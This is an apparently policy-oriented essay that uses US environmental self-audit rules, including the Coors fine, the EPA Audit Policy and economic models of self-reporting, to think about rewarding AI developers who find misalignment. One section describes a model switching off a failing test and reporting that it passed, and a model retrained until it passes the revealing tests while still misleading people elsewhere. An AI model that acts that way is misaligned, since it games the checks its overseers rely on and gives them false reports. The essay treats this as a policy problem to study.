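# Rewarding AI developers who find misalignment: lessons from environmental self-audit privilege and reduced penalties

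## Why regulators reward firms that report their own violations

Some regulators treat a firm more leniently when it has found, disclosed and corrected its own violation of the law. Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" for any rule that protects a party from liability if it meets set conditions. In the United States, the best-known rules that reward self-reporting are in environmental regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, announced in 1986 that it would not routinely ask firms for their internal audit reports. From 1993, state legislatures went further and passed statutes that kept such reports secret or barred penalties. The EPA responded in December 1995 with its Audit Policy, which reduced penalties, and revised the policy in 2000. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are in a similar position when they test their own models for dangerous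 behaviour, and anyone drafting a reward for them can learn from the environmental rules.

Policies that reward self-reporting start from the self-audit, a firm's systematic check of its own compliance. At a large plant, this takes a lot of work. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, whose technicians had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities and then interpret four to seven million readings. Regulators cannot do that work for every firm, so much of the information they might want exists only if firms collect it.

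A firm that audits itself also creates evidence against itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe several ways this evidence gets out. A disgruntled employee may blow the whistle, a loyal one may have to testify under oath, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain the files, or a copy may reach the EPA in an unmarked envelope. A written audit also records what the firm knew and when. Naymark (1996), in *The Future of California's Environmental Self-Audit Policy*, reports the view of the National District Attorneys Association that a company's own documents may be the only evidence of its knowledge and intent, which prosecutors must prove for many environmental crimes. A strict penalty therefore both encourages and discourages self-auditing. It gives the firm a reason to comply, which at a complex plant requires checking for violations. But it also makes each discovery expensive, so a firm that expects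 no inspection may prefer not to look.

### The Coors case

Brewing beer releases volatile organic compounds (VOCs), vapours that contribute to smog. Until the early 1990s, regulators thought the amounts were trivial. A 1985 EPA document called them negligible, and a 1983 study by California's air regulator put the emissions from brewing 20.7 million barrels a year at 42 to 43 tons. Coors Brewing Company, which made about 20 million barrels a year in Colorado, measured its own emissions. According to Volokh's *Carrots over Sticks* (1997), the study took 18 months, cost $1.5 million and found 650 to 750 tons a year. A law review note, *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* (1995), puts the cost at $1 million and the emissions at nearly 850 tons. Either way, Coors emitted at least fifteen times what the California study implied.

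Coors reported the result to the Colorado Department of Health. On 22 July 1993 the department fined the company $1.05 million, the department's largest ever fine for air pollution. The order listed 189 violations. By Volokh's count, only 33 concerned the emissions themselves, and the other 156 were missing notices and permits for sources that he says nobody had known about before the study. Volokh worked at the Reason Foundation, a think tank in Los Angeles, and was arguing for laws to protect firms like Coors. The note also supports such laws, and adds that poor equipment was apparently not to blame for the emissions and that Coors was simply the first brewer to examine them comprehensively.

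In February 1994 Coors settled with Colorado for $237,000. This included a civil penalty of $100,000 and a payment of $137,000, the amount the state calculated Coors had saved by not preventing the pollution (Creighton 1996, *Colorado's Environmental Audit Privilege Statute*). Coors also gave up 70 tons of emission allowances and accepted a timetable for bringing every source into compliance within two years.

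The health department denied that it had punished Coors for disclosing voluntarily. It said the law required Coors to analyse and disclose its emissions, that officials had long suspected the brewery, and that they had issued its 1990 and 1991 permits on the understanding that Coors would carry out a full study. Coors maintained that it had no duty to report. Creighton records both claims without choosing between them. If the department was right, the most famous example of a firm being punished for reporting its own violations is a weak one.

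*Moving Beyond the Body Count* replies that firms act on what they believe about enforcement, whether or not they are right. It cites a survey in which a third of corporate legal officers thought self-audits risky. It also reports a statement by a lawyer at Trial Lawyers for Public Justice, an advocacy group, that surveys of state attorneys general had found only one case of audit information being used in an enforcement action. The fear seems to have been much greater than the record justified, but it still matters to someone designing a reward because it can affect whether a firm audits.

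Within a year of the fine, Colorado's legislature passed the first state law to bar penalties for violations that a firm disclosed voluntarily. It took effect on 1 June 1994. The bill predated the fine, although Volokh calls the Coors episode the catalyst. *Pollution Absolution*, a report in the newspaper Westword written while the bill was before the legislature, traces it to 1989, when smaller businesses complained that the health department was fining them after they reported their own violations. The state Senate passed a first version that year, but it died in the House. A second version passed the House in 1992, but its sponsor withdrew it when Governor Roy Romer threatened a veto. Coors had backed the measure from the start. The fine gave supporters of the stalled bill a well-known example, a smaller role than the usual account implies.

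Coors did not set off the wider movement either. Oregon passed the first state law on audit secrecy in 1993, and Creighton dates the run of state statutes from 22 July of that year, the day of the fine. Colorado contributed the bar on penalties. In March 1995 Senators Mark Hatfield and Hank Brown introduced a federal bill with a similar section, and Hatfield credited the idea to Colorado in his remarks in the Congressional Record (1995). Congress had passed no such law by early 1997, but by then 21 states had adopted some kind of audit law or policy.

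### The two parts of a fine

The Coors settlement had two parts because US environmental fines generally do. According to the EPA, one part is for the severity, or "gravity", of the violation, and the other recaptures what the violator gained by failing to comply. The gravity-based penalty is the punitive part. A regulator may also recover the economic benefit, which is the money a firm saved by, for instance, not buying a filter. On Volokh's account, the original $1.05 million was all civil penalty, with the economic benefit still to be added. The settlement therefore cut the punitive part by about nine-tenths and still took back the savings.

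Regulators have a reason to waive the gravity-based penalty, which is meant to deter violations, when a firm reports itself. If the firm has already found, disclosed and corrected the violation, a heavy penalty for its seriousness mostly discourages other firms from searching, and the regulator loses information it had little chance of getting any other way. The waiver does weaken deterrence somewhat, since a firm that counts on leniency may take less care to avoid violations. Opponents of the Colorado bill feared a more blatant abuse, according to Westword, in which habitual offenders would report years of violations in one audit and escape punishment.

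If a firm could keep the money it saved by breaking the law, Creighton points out, it could gain an advantage over competitors and then disclose the violation to avoid a penalty. Recovering the savings puts the firm roughly where it would have been had it complied. The EPA objected to Colorado's bill on these grounds before it became law, complaining that violators would "reap all the economic benefits of even the most serious violations".

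Volokh thought that talk of a level playing field was unfair to Coors, which had paid for the study and then for the settlement while its rivals learned from the results for free. He has a point about the cost of the study, and a regulator might address it by giving a firm credit for what its audit cost. His point does not weaken the case for recovering what the firm saved through the violation. However, a firm that would never have been caught loses money by reporting, even when the regulator waives the whole gravity-based penalty, because it gives up savings it could have kept.

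### Three instruments and one discharge

Legislatures and agencies have used three instruments to encourage self-audits, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose a metal-plating plant audits itself and finds that a drain has carried rinse water into a river for two years without a permit. The plant saved $80,000 by not treating the water properly, which is its economic benefit from the violation. For a discharge this serious, the regulator would normally add a gravity-based penalty of $200,000.

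**Audit privilege** is a legal right to withhold a self-audit report from regulators and courts. Oregon's law offered only this right. The plant could withhold the memorandum in which its engineers discuss how they missed the drain, provided that it promptly began fixing the problem. The privilege doesn't cover the drain itself, so an inspector who samples the river can still build a case and seek the full $280,000. Gale Norton, Colorado's attorney general, interpreted her state's privilege the same way in *Formal Opinion No. 98-3* (1998). She wrote that the age of a holding tank is a fact that regulators may have, even if it appears in an audit report, but that the auditor's analysis that the tank needs replacing within ten years is privileged unless another rule requires the firm to report it.

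**Penalty immunity** is a statutory bar on penalties for a violation that the firm found, disclosed and corrected itself. Colorado's law combined it with a privilege. If the plant reports the drain and repairs it in time, the state can order a clean-up but cannot fine the company, which keeps the $80,000. The law presumes the disclosure was voluntary, so the agency must prove otherwise before it can impose a penalty. Norton defended this as codified discretion, since prosecutors already choose when to forgo a penalty and the legislature had made that choice in advance.

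**Penalty mitigation** means that a regulator reduces the penalty for a violation if the firm discloses it and meets stated conditions. The EPA's Audit Policy is the main example. Grayson and Riewer (1997) explain in *EPA's Audit Policy and State Audit-Privilege Laws* that the agency waives the whole gravity-based penalty for a firm that meets nine conditions, and 75 percent of it for a firm that meets all of them except discovery through a systematic audit or similar programme. The plant would pay $80,000 with the full waiver and $130,000 with the partial one. The policy is a guideline for officials, and critics object that it contains no promise a firm could enforce, as Pfaff and Sanchirico note. It also doesn't make audit reports secret, since the EPA says only that it will not routinely ask for them.

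| Instrument | Can the regulator get the audit report? | What the plant may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $280,000 |
| Audit privilege alone | No, if the plant promptly corrects the violation | $280,000, if the regulator can prove the violation from other evidence |
| Penalty immunity alone | Yes | Nothing |
| Penalty mitigation | Yes, though not as a routine request | $80,000 or $130,000 |

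Privilege, immunity and mitigation each address a different fear, though people who argue about these laws often confuse them. Privilege matters most to a firm worried about lawsuits from neighbours or environmental groups, because a waiver by the regulator does not bind them. Immunity and mitigation matter to a firm worried about the regulator. They only work if the regulator learns of the violation, so they give the firm a reason to report it, which privilege alone does not.

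### The same problem at an AI developer

A developer trains a large AI model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on examples and graded tasks. Because the developer does not write the model's behaviour directly, the finished model can behave in ways that nobody chose. **Misalignment** is behaviour of an AI model that departs from what its developer intended or instructed. **Deception** is misalignment in which a model misleads its developer or user. For example, a model that writes software might switch off a failing test and then report that the test passed.

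Developers look for such behaviour by setting the model staged tasks and reading through records of its work. This search resembles a self-audit, and it raises the same problem when a discovery has legal consequences. A **halt trigger** is a finding that, under a law or agreement, obliges a developer to stop training or deployment (releasing the model for use). Suppose that a statute requires a developer to stop training as soon as it finds its model deceiving the people who test it. The legislature wants to keep a dangerous model from growing more capable, but a developer that never makes the finding never has to stop. It can run fewer tests, or define deception so narrowly that little qualifies. The developer that tests hardest loses weeks or months while a rival that tests less continues training, much as Coors was penalised for emissions that other brewers had not yet measured.

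A developer that sees signs of deception can also avoid the halt in a way that looks diligent, by training the model on the test cases that revealed the problem and rewarding it for passing them. This may remove the underlying tendency, but it may also produce a model that behaves well on those cases and still misleads people in situations the tests do not cover. The tests would then no longer detect the remaining problem. Similarly, a plant could get clean readings by moving its sampling point upstream of the drain, even if it kept polluting.

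One main reason the environmental rules do not carry over intact is that misalignment is usually not an offence. Coors wanted relief from a fine for breaking Colorado's air pollution law. A developer whose model deceives its testers has, in most cases, broken no law by training it, so a regulator has no gravity-based penalty to waive. The developer instead fears having to halt, which would cause delay and lose it ground to competitors. A regulator cannot simply forgive the halt as it might forgive a fine, because stopping is the safety measure.

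The other reason is that the repair is hard to verify. When the plating works seals its drain, an inspector can visit the site and sample the river. When a developer retrains a deceptive model, the obvious evidence of repair is that the model now passes the tests it failed before, but a model that had only become better at passing those tests would produce the same result. Both the Audit Policy and Colorado's immunity require the firm to correct the violation before it collects the reward. An outsider may have no reliable way to tell whether the developer of a deceptive model has met that condition.

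## Calculating when a firm will look, report and repair

A firm that may be breaking the law must decide whether to look for violations, whether to report any it finds, and whether to repair them. Since the 1990s, economists have modelled these decisions by comparing the expected cost of each option, which is a possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. A reward can change one decision without changing the others. A firm may report the violations it already knows about but still have no reason to look for more, or it may look for violations and repair what it finds without reporting it.

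### When the firm already knows

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled a regulator that examines people at random and fines those who have committed a harmful act. If the chance of examination is p and the fine is s, the expected fine is ps, and anyone who gains more than ps from the act will commit it. Suppose the regulator offers a smaller fine, r, to anyone who reports the act. Offenders will report if r is no higher than ps. If the regulator sets r equal to ps, offenders pay the same on average as before, so the same people are deterred.

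The regulator saves money because it no longer has to inspect plants that report their own violations. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 plants commit a violation and that inspectors visit one plant in ten. Without self-reporting, they make 100 visits. If the 200 violators report themselves, inspectors can visit the other 800 plants at the same rate with 80 visits. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, since they face a certain small fine instead of an uncertain large one.

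To bring offenders forward, the discount on a sanction s must be at least s − ps, which shrinks as the chance of detection, p, rises. Kaplow and Shavell compared this to a criminal confession, where a suspect should get a larger reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence than after they have built a case. They thought real discounts were often too modest, given how unlikely punishment was for people who kept quiet.

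Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to this kind of model and found two further advantages of self-reporting. Firms that report always clean up when it is worth doing, while firms that don't report clean up only if the regulator catches them. For example, if inspectors find one hidden leak in ten, the other nine continue. The government can also, at no extra cost, raise the penalty for firms that don't report, so it needs less enforcement to deter the same number of violations.

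These results depend on firms knowing what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a firm may not realise this, for instance when it doesn't know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A discount for disclosure can lead that firm to report only if it is also large enough to make searching for violations worthwhile.

### Why liability discourages searching

A company is generally liable for offences its employees commit at work, which gives it a reason to prevent them. But if it monitors its staff closely, it may uncover offences that it must then pay for. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem and proposed making the company's fine depend on how much it had monitored.

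*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) separates preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as financial controls, make misconduct harder or less profitable without affecting the chance of detection. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every offence however careful it was. This encourages prevention but can discourage policing, because a firm that polices itself is more likely to be held liable.

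The alternative is duty-based liability, under which a firm pays only if it failed to do something the law required, such as monitoring its staff. A firm that meets its duties is therefore not penalized for violations its policing uncovers. Duty-based liability also helps the firm deter its employees, who might otherwise doubt that it would carry out an investigation that could only hurt it. But a firm that meets its duties doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so it may produce more of a harmful product than it would if it had to pay.

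Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a composite of the two. The law sets a high penalty and reduces it for firms that monitor and report, but even a firm that does everything required pays the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm is $50,000 and the chance of detection is one in two, the firm pays $100,000 when the harm is detected, so its average payment equals the harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, apply similar reasoning to violations the firm does not know about. In their model, the firm cannot repair a problem until it has investigated, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to find whatever the firm leaves unrepaired. In one of their examples, the chance of detection is 15 percent if the firm has not investigated and 30 percent if it has.

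Suppose, with those chances, that a leak causes $90,000 of harm and costs $60,000 to repair, so society gains from the repair. The regulator sets the fine at $300,000 so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay 30 percent of that, or $90,000, the full cost of the harm. A firm that knows about the leak will repair it, because the repair costs less than the expected fine. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 15 percent of $300,000, or $45,000, so it would rather risk the fine than pay to find the leak and then spend another $60,000 to repair it.

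The general result can be stated in symbols. Let h be the harm, c the cost of repair, i the cost of investigating and F the fine. Let p₀ be the chance of detection without an investigation and p₁ the higher chance with one, and set F so that p₁F = h. Then:

- Society gains from an investigation if i is less than the expected value of h − c, counting only harms worth repairing.
- The firm gains if i is less than the expected value of p₀F − c on those harms, minus the expected value of (p₁ − p₀)F on the harms not worth repairing.

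The firm's gain is smaller because it values a repair at p₀F, which is less than h, and because it expects to pay more in fines for problems it finds but does not repair. Public debate had focused on the extra fines, but Pfaff and Sanchirico pointed out that the undervalued repairs also matter.

Their ideal remedy is to charge firms that did not investigate a higher fine. In the example this would be $600,000, which makes the expected fine $90,000 whether or not the firm has looked. A regulator usually cannot see how hard a firm searched, though, so they propose three substitutes it can observe:

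- **How the regulator found the violation.** Internal documents are more likely to lead the regulator to a violation if the firm has investigated. The regulator can therefore charge less when it used such documents. In their example, documents play a part in 70 percent of detections among firms that investigated and 20 percent among firms that did not. The fines they print, one-third of the harm with documents and eight times the harm without, do not produce the equal expected fines they describe. Four-thirds and eight times do.
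- **Whether the firm disclosed.** If disclosures are truthful, only a firm that has investigated can make one, so a discount for disclosure also rewards searching. But a firm might confess to small violations to distract the regulator from large ones, or invent a moderate violation without having looked at all.
- **Whether the firm would have repaired the violation had it known.** The regulator adds a fine for violations that were cheap enough to repair, which punishes the firm for not looking. To do this it has to know what repairs cost.

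All three differ from the Audit Policy, which requires both disclosure and repair. Pfaff and Sanchirico would reduce the fine even for a firm that investigated and did not fix the problem, because the remaining fine already gives it a reason to make any worthwhile repair. They also assume that an investigation always reveals the problem and that a repair always removes it. An AI developer cannot count on either, since tests can miss deception and retraining can hide it.

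### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has a 0.2 chance of having committed a violation it does not know about. An audit costs $10,000 and would reveal any violation, which would cost $30,000 to repair. The fine is $1 million. The regulator has a 0.1 chance of finding an unreported violation, in which case the firm pays both the fine and the cost of repair.

Without an audit, the firm's expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,030,000, or $20,600. If it audits and discloses, it always pays for the audit, and if there is a violation, it also pays for the repair and the reduced fine. With 75 percent off the fine, its expected cost is $10,000 + 0.2 × ($30,000 + $250,000), or $66,000.

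| What the firm does | Expected cost if the chance of detection is 0.1 | Expected cost if it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not audit | $20,600 | $82,400 |
| Audits, discloses and repairs, with the full fine | $216,000 | $216,000 |
| The same, with 75% off the fine | $66,000 | $66,000 |
| The same, with 100% off the fine | $16,000 | $16,000 |

When the regulator finds one violation in ten, only the full waiver makes the audit worthwhile. When it finds four in ten, a 75 percent reduction is enough. The reward is the same size in both columns, but not looking costs the firm more when the regulator finds more violations. Rewards and inspections therefore work together, and if a regulator cuts inspections because firms are reporting, the firms may stop. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly argue that the savings from self-reporting are limited, because even if every firm disclosed, the EPA would have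 to keep its inspectors ready for its threat to remain credible.

With these figures, a 75 percent penalty reduction works only if the chance of detection is above about 0.32, and even the full waiver fails if the chance is below about 0.08. Below that level, the regulator could pay firms to report. Kaplow and Shavell note that payments for telling the truth could improve results in their model, but Arlen and Kraakman warn that a firm might encourage misconduct to profit from it and then collect the reward for reporting it. More inspections would avoid that danger.

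With the same figures, including a 0.1 chance of detection, a regulator must reduce the fine much further to encourage searching than to encourage disclosure. A firm that already knows about a violation, and need not repair it, will disclose if the reduced fine is at most $100,000, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If disclosure also commits the firm to a repair, the limit falls to $73,000, because a firm that stays silent has a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding the $30,000 repair cost. A firm that has yet to audit will do so only if the reduced fine is at most $23,000. Audits cost $10,000 each and one in five finds a violation, so each discovery costs $50,000 in audits. If the regulator charged $60,000, firms that already knew about their violations would disclose them, but the others would have no reason to audit.

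Guerrero and Innes (2008) reach the same conclusion with a more general model in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*. If auditing costs anything, the fine for a firm that reports must be below the expected fine for one that does not. A regulator is unlikely to know each firm's audit costs, so any single discount will persuade some firms to audit and not others.

### Repairing in silence

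The firm could also audit, repair any violation it finds and say nothing. Let q be the chance that the regulator later discovers a repaired violation, which might happen if an inspector finds old records or an employee talks. Silent repair then costs $10,000 + 0.2 × ($30,000 + q × $1,000,000), or $16,000 + $200,000q.

A firm does better by disclosing a violation than by staying silent only if the reduced fine is less than the expected fine for a concealed violation. With 75 percent off, the chance of discovery, q, must be above 0.25. With a full waiver, any chance of discovery is enough, provided that disclosing costs the firm nothing else. Whether the firm discloses is a separate question from whether it audits. Suppose inspectors raise their chance of finding a continuing violation to 0.4 by sampling rivers more often, but cannot detect a leak that has stopped. The firm will audit and then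 repair in silence for $16,000 unless the waiver is complete, in which case it is indifferent between silence and disclosure.

A regulator can make disclosure more attractive by raising the penalty for concealment. If a firm that hid a known violation faced a $3 million fine, disclosing with the 75 percent discount would cost less than staying silent once q passed about 0.08. Stronger rules against concealment can also discourage audits. When the chance of detecting a continuing violation is 0.1 and q is zero, the firm will audit without any reward, because silent repair is cheaper than not knowing. If q rises to 0.1, silent repair costs $36,000 and the firm prefers not to look, unless the regulator also offers a nearly complete waiver.

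Silent repair may be enough for a regulator that only wants clean water. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, repair removes all the harm and with it the fine, so nothing is lost if the firm doesn't report the problem. Disclosure is more valuable when other firms may have the same problem, as other brewers did when Coors measured its emissions, or when somebody outside the firm needs to check the repair. Both reasons apply to an AI developer that finds deception in its model.

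### The objection that a waiver weakens deterrence

The main objection to these rewards is that they make the original violation cheaper. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, David Dana argued in 1996 that immunity for violations found in audits would weaken firms' incentives to prevent and fix them. The worked example supports him. With no reward and a 0.1 chance of detection, each violation costs the firm $103,000 on average, so it would spend up to $10,300 on precautions that cut the chance of a violation from 0.2 to 0.1. With a full waiver, each violation costs it only the $30,000 repair, so it would spend up to $3,000 on the same precautions.

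Pfaff and Sanchirico reply that a regulator can encourage auditing by raising the fine for firms that do not investigate. They add that Dana himself concluded by recommending higher fines for violations found by outsiders. In the example, the regulator could fine a firm $73,000 if it discloses a violation and raise the fine for other violators to just over $1.5 million. Including the repair, a disclosed violation would again cost the firm $103,000, so the firm would have as much reason to prevent it as before. Auditing would cost $30,600 on average, slightly less than not auditing.

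The reply has conditions that real policies may not meet:

- The regulator must be able to raise the fine for silence. Kaplow and Shavell cap fines at what the offender can pay, and a legislature may set a lower limit. If the fine cannot rise, the regulator has to inspect more often instead. In the example, it would need to raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to about 0.15.
- The regulator needs a fair estimate of how likely it is to catch a silent firm, and of how much an audit changes that likelihood. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the EPA ask firms for statistical evidence, since they are the ones complaining that audits expose them.
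- The disclosure must be truthful and complete. Otherwise a firm can buy leniency with a minor violation while it hides a serious one.

Some loss of deterrence may be worth accepting. In Guerrero and Innes's model, stronger protection leads more firms to audit but makes those firms less careful. They show that a small discount from the expected fine still reduces total costs, because the firms with the lowest audit costs begin to audit, which limits the harm from accidents, and their care hardly changes. A complete waiver could reduce care much more, so this result does not justify one. The regulator can offset part of the loss of care by continuing to penalise poor precautions separately, whether or not the firm reports an accident.

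Recovering the economic benefit also helps deter violations, but it raises the chance of detection above which reporting saves a firm money. The plating plant would owe $80,000 if it reported and received the full waiver, and $280,000 if it were caught. Leaving aside the cost of repair, reporting would therefore save it money only if the chance of detection were above about 29 percent. Under Colorado's immunity, the plant would report at any chance of detection, but it would also have little reason to avoid the violation.

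## Setting the conditions for a reduced penalty: the EPA Audit Policy

Under the Audit Policy, the EPA reduces a firm's fine only if the firm meets conditions on how it found the violation, how quickly it reported it and what it did next. Without these conditions, a firm could claim the reduction by reporting a violation after an inspector had already arrived, or by reporting the same leak every year. The EPA set the main conditions in 1995 and has adjusted the details since.

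### How the policy developed

The EPA's *Environmental Auditing Policy Statement* (1986; interim version November 1985) encouraged firms to audit themselves, both to comply with the law and to find hazards it did not cover. According to the EPA, the statement also explained when officials might ask for audit reports and how enforcement staff might respond to firms that audited.

The EPA introduced set discounts nine years later. In April 1995 it asked for comments on incentives for firms that disclosed and corrected their violations, in the *Voluntary Environmental Self-Policing and Self-Disclosure Interim Policy Statement* (1995). The final version that December, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), offered to remove or substantially reduce the gravity-based penalty. Firms had ten days to report a violation. According to the EPA's *Audit Policy Interpretive Guidance* (1997), a firm that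 took 30 days did not qualify, but officials could still give it some credit for good faith under their ordinary penalty rules.

After a review, the EPA extended the disclosure deadline to 21 days in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In the agency's survey of users, 88 percent said they would use the policy again. The survey covered only firms that had come forward, so the agency could not learn from it why others had not.

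In 2008 the EPA added more generous terms for firms that had recently bought a facility, and in December 2015 it moved most disclosures to an automated website. Neither change altered the nine conditions for an ordinary disclosure, which the agency still listed on its website in June 2026.

### The nine conditions

The EPA gave its reasons for each condition in 2000. The EPA (2021) later explained, in answers to frequently asked questions, how it interprets the conditions.

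A firm meets the condition of **systematic discovery** if it found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. An audit must be documented, periodic and objective. A compliance management system operates day to day, with written procedures, named people in charge, monitoring, and a way for staff to report problems without retaliation. The condition reserves the full penalty reduction for firms that search for violations, rather than those that find one by chance. A firm that relies on its management system must document how the system works and how it found the violation, and the EPA may require the firm to publish a description. Firms do not have to announce an audit in advance, so a firm's own records may be the only evidence that one took place.

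**Voluntary discovery** means that no statute, permit, order or settlement required the monitoring that revealed the violation. If the law requires a factory to monitor its smokestack, the factory gets no penalty reduction for violations the monitor detects. Officials can check the firm's permits and settlements to see whether the monitoring was required. A firm can still qualify if the law requires it to report what it found, since only the discovery has to be voluntary.

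This exclusion can be broad. Holders of a major air permit, called a Title V permit, must certify at least once a year that they comply with it, and the EPA generally gives no credit for violations they find while preparing the certificate. Coors might have failed the same condition if the Colorado health department was right that the law required the company's emissions study. If a statute required AI developers to test for deception, a reward with this condition would not cover anything they found through those tests.

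**Prompt disclosure** requires the firm to report in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law requires it. This prevents a firm from holding back a finding until an inspection looks likely. The period begins when any director, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think that a violation may have occurred. Officials judge this by what a prudent person with the same information would think, so managers cannot postpone the deadline by saying they are unconvinced. In return, the firm can report that it "may have" broken the law without admitting that it did. The website checks whether the report came within 21 days of discovery, but the firm supplies the discovery date. To challenge that date, officials would need evidence such as an email showing that an employee knew earlier.

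The EPA also requires **independent discovery and disclosure**. The firm must come forward before an inspection or investigation begins, before anyone files a complaint or gives notice of a lawsuit, and before a whistleblower reports the violation. This stops firms from earning a reduced penalty by confessing when they are about to be caught, which is also when Kaplow and Shavell would reduce the penalty least. The agency can compare the date of the disclosure with its own files, so this condition is easier to verify than most. A firm that did not know about a civil investigation and acted in good faith may still qualify, and an inspection at one plant does not automatically disqualify the firm's other plants.

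Under **correction and remediation**, the firm must correct the violation within 60 days of discovering it and repair any harm. Without this condition, a firm could report a leak and receive a reduced penalty without fixing it. The firm certifies the correction in writing, and the EPA may require a public, binding agreement for complicated repairs. If a violation can't be undone, such as shipping hazardous waste without the required paperwork, the firm can still qualify if it prevents a repeat and completes any remaining steps, like filing a missed report late.

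**Preventing recurrence** is a condition aimed at firms that repair the damage without fixing its cause. The firm agrees in writing to take preventive steps, which may include better audits. At settlement, the EPA has only the firm's promise, which is tested later if the violation happens again.

The policy also requires **no repeat violations**. A firm is ineligible if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years, or within the past five as part of a pattern across its facilities. This stops a firm from relying on the discount to keep polluting. Officials look for earlier orders, complaints, notices of violation and penalty reductions, and they count from the date the firm received notice. A corporate pattern was the reason for a denial in less than one percent of cases between 1995 and 2020, partly because the EPA treats hundreds of violations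 from one audit as a single disclosure.

The **other violations excluded** include those that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment. The EPA decides this case by case. The exclusion keeps a firm from escaping punishment for a disaster by reporting it. The policy also excludes violations of a court order or settlement, since a firm would have little reason to honour a settlement it could break without penalty.

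The last condition is **cooperation**. The firm must give the EPA the information it needs to judge the other eight conditions, and must not hide or destroy evidence. This guards against a firm confessing to part of a problem while concealing the worst of it. If officials cannot judge eligibility any other way, they may ask for the audit report, but a regional office that wants to do this must notify headquarters.

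In practice, firms themselves certify that they meet the conditions, and the agency verifies the details if it decides that a disclosure warrants enforcement action. Many of the conditions therefore depend on firms being honest or fearing that someone will later contradict them.

### What the firm receives

Suppose a firm discharges waste without a permit. The gravity-based penalty would be $400,000, and the firm saved $60,000 by not treating the waste.

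| Conditions met | Gravity-based penalty | Economic benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| All except systematic discovery | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Any other condition missing | $400,000 | $60,000 | $460,000 |

Systematic discovery saves this firm $100,000, but missing any other condition would cost it much more. A firm that reports on day 22 loses the whole discount under the policy, although officials may reduce the fine somewhat for good faith. A firm entitled to the 75 percent reduction can earn a further cut by doing more than the policy requires, such as making repairs unusually quickly. The discounts apply only in settlements, so a firm that fights the case in court cannot claim them.

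The firm may not have to pay the $60,000 either. The EPA can waive the economic benefit when it is insignificant, and many of its penalty rules set an amount below which officials do not routinely collect it. *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self Disclosure of Violations*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that the agency had sought the economic benefit in less than one percent of more than 10,500 disclosures. Many of those disclosures concerned late or missing paperwork, which saves a firm little. For small violations, penalty mitigation has therefore worked much like the penalty immunity that the EPA opposes in state law.

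If the agency collects the economic benefit, a firm that already knows about this violation saves money by reporting it only if its chance of being caught is above about 13 percent. With the 75 percent reduction, the chance must be above about 35 percent. Both figures leave out the cost of repair.

The EPA also offers protection from criminal referral, which means it will generally not recommend that prosecutors charge the firm. A firm can qualify without systematic discovery if it meets every other condition, acted in good faith, and adopts a systematic approach to preventing a recurrence. The protection does not apply if senior managers took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, or if the firm's practice was to conceal or condone violations. Individual employees can still face charges. The Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute, so the EPA can promise only its own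 recommendation.

Finally, the agency promises not to request or use an audit report to start an investigation. If it has independent evidence of a violation, however, it may seek any relevant information, including the report, so the promise then gives firms little protection. The policy defines an audit report as the documented analysis, conclusions and recommendations, excluding the underlying data and any testimony about the audit.

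Because the policy is only guidance, the EPA can depart from any of these promises in a particular case or revise them without public notice.

### Terms for new owners

By 2008, more than 3,500 companies had used the policy at nearly 10,000 facilities, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Interim EPA Policy Gives New Facility Owners a 'Clean Start'* (2008). Most of the violations they disclosed concerned recordkeeping and reporting. The EPA (2008) wanted disclosures that would lead to significant cuts in pollution, and offered better terms to firms that had just bought a facility. Buyers often inspect a plant closely around the time of purchase, may have set aside money for repairs, and did not cause the violations they find.

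The EPA gives a new owner nine months after the purchase to disclose violations or sign an audit agreement, which sets a schedule for auditing and reporting. If the new owner meets the conditions, it pays no penalty for the period before it took over. It also keeps any savings from delayed capital spending if it makes the repairs on time. It must still pay for the running costs it avoided after the purchase.

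Suppose $45,000 of the $60,000 in the example came from delaying the purchase of treatment equipment, and $15,000 came from not paying to run it for three years. If the plant changed hands after the second year, the new owner would owe $5,000 under these terms.

The agency also relaxed several conditions for new owners:

- A review before the purchase counts as systematic discovery, although it happens only once.
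- Violations that required monitoring would have revealed can qualify if the buyer discloses them, or signs an audit agreement, before that monitoring first falls due.
- A buyer has up to 45 days after the purchase to report violations it found beforehand.
- Violations that began under the old owner can qualify even if they caused serious harm, unless they led to a death, an evacuation or a similarly grave event.

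To prevent sham sales, the EPA requires the buyer to certify that it was not responsible for the plant's compliance before the purchase and could not have prevented the violations. The buyer and seller must not have had a common parent company, and neither may have held the largest ownership share of the other.

Leniency toward a buyer weakens deterrence less than leniency toward the firm that broke the law, and the EPA can still pursue the seller. But it may still weaken deterrence somewhat, because buyers who expect leniency can pay more for a neglected plant, so part of the benefit may reach the owner who neglected it.

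### How the portal sorts disclosures

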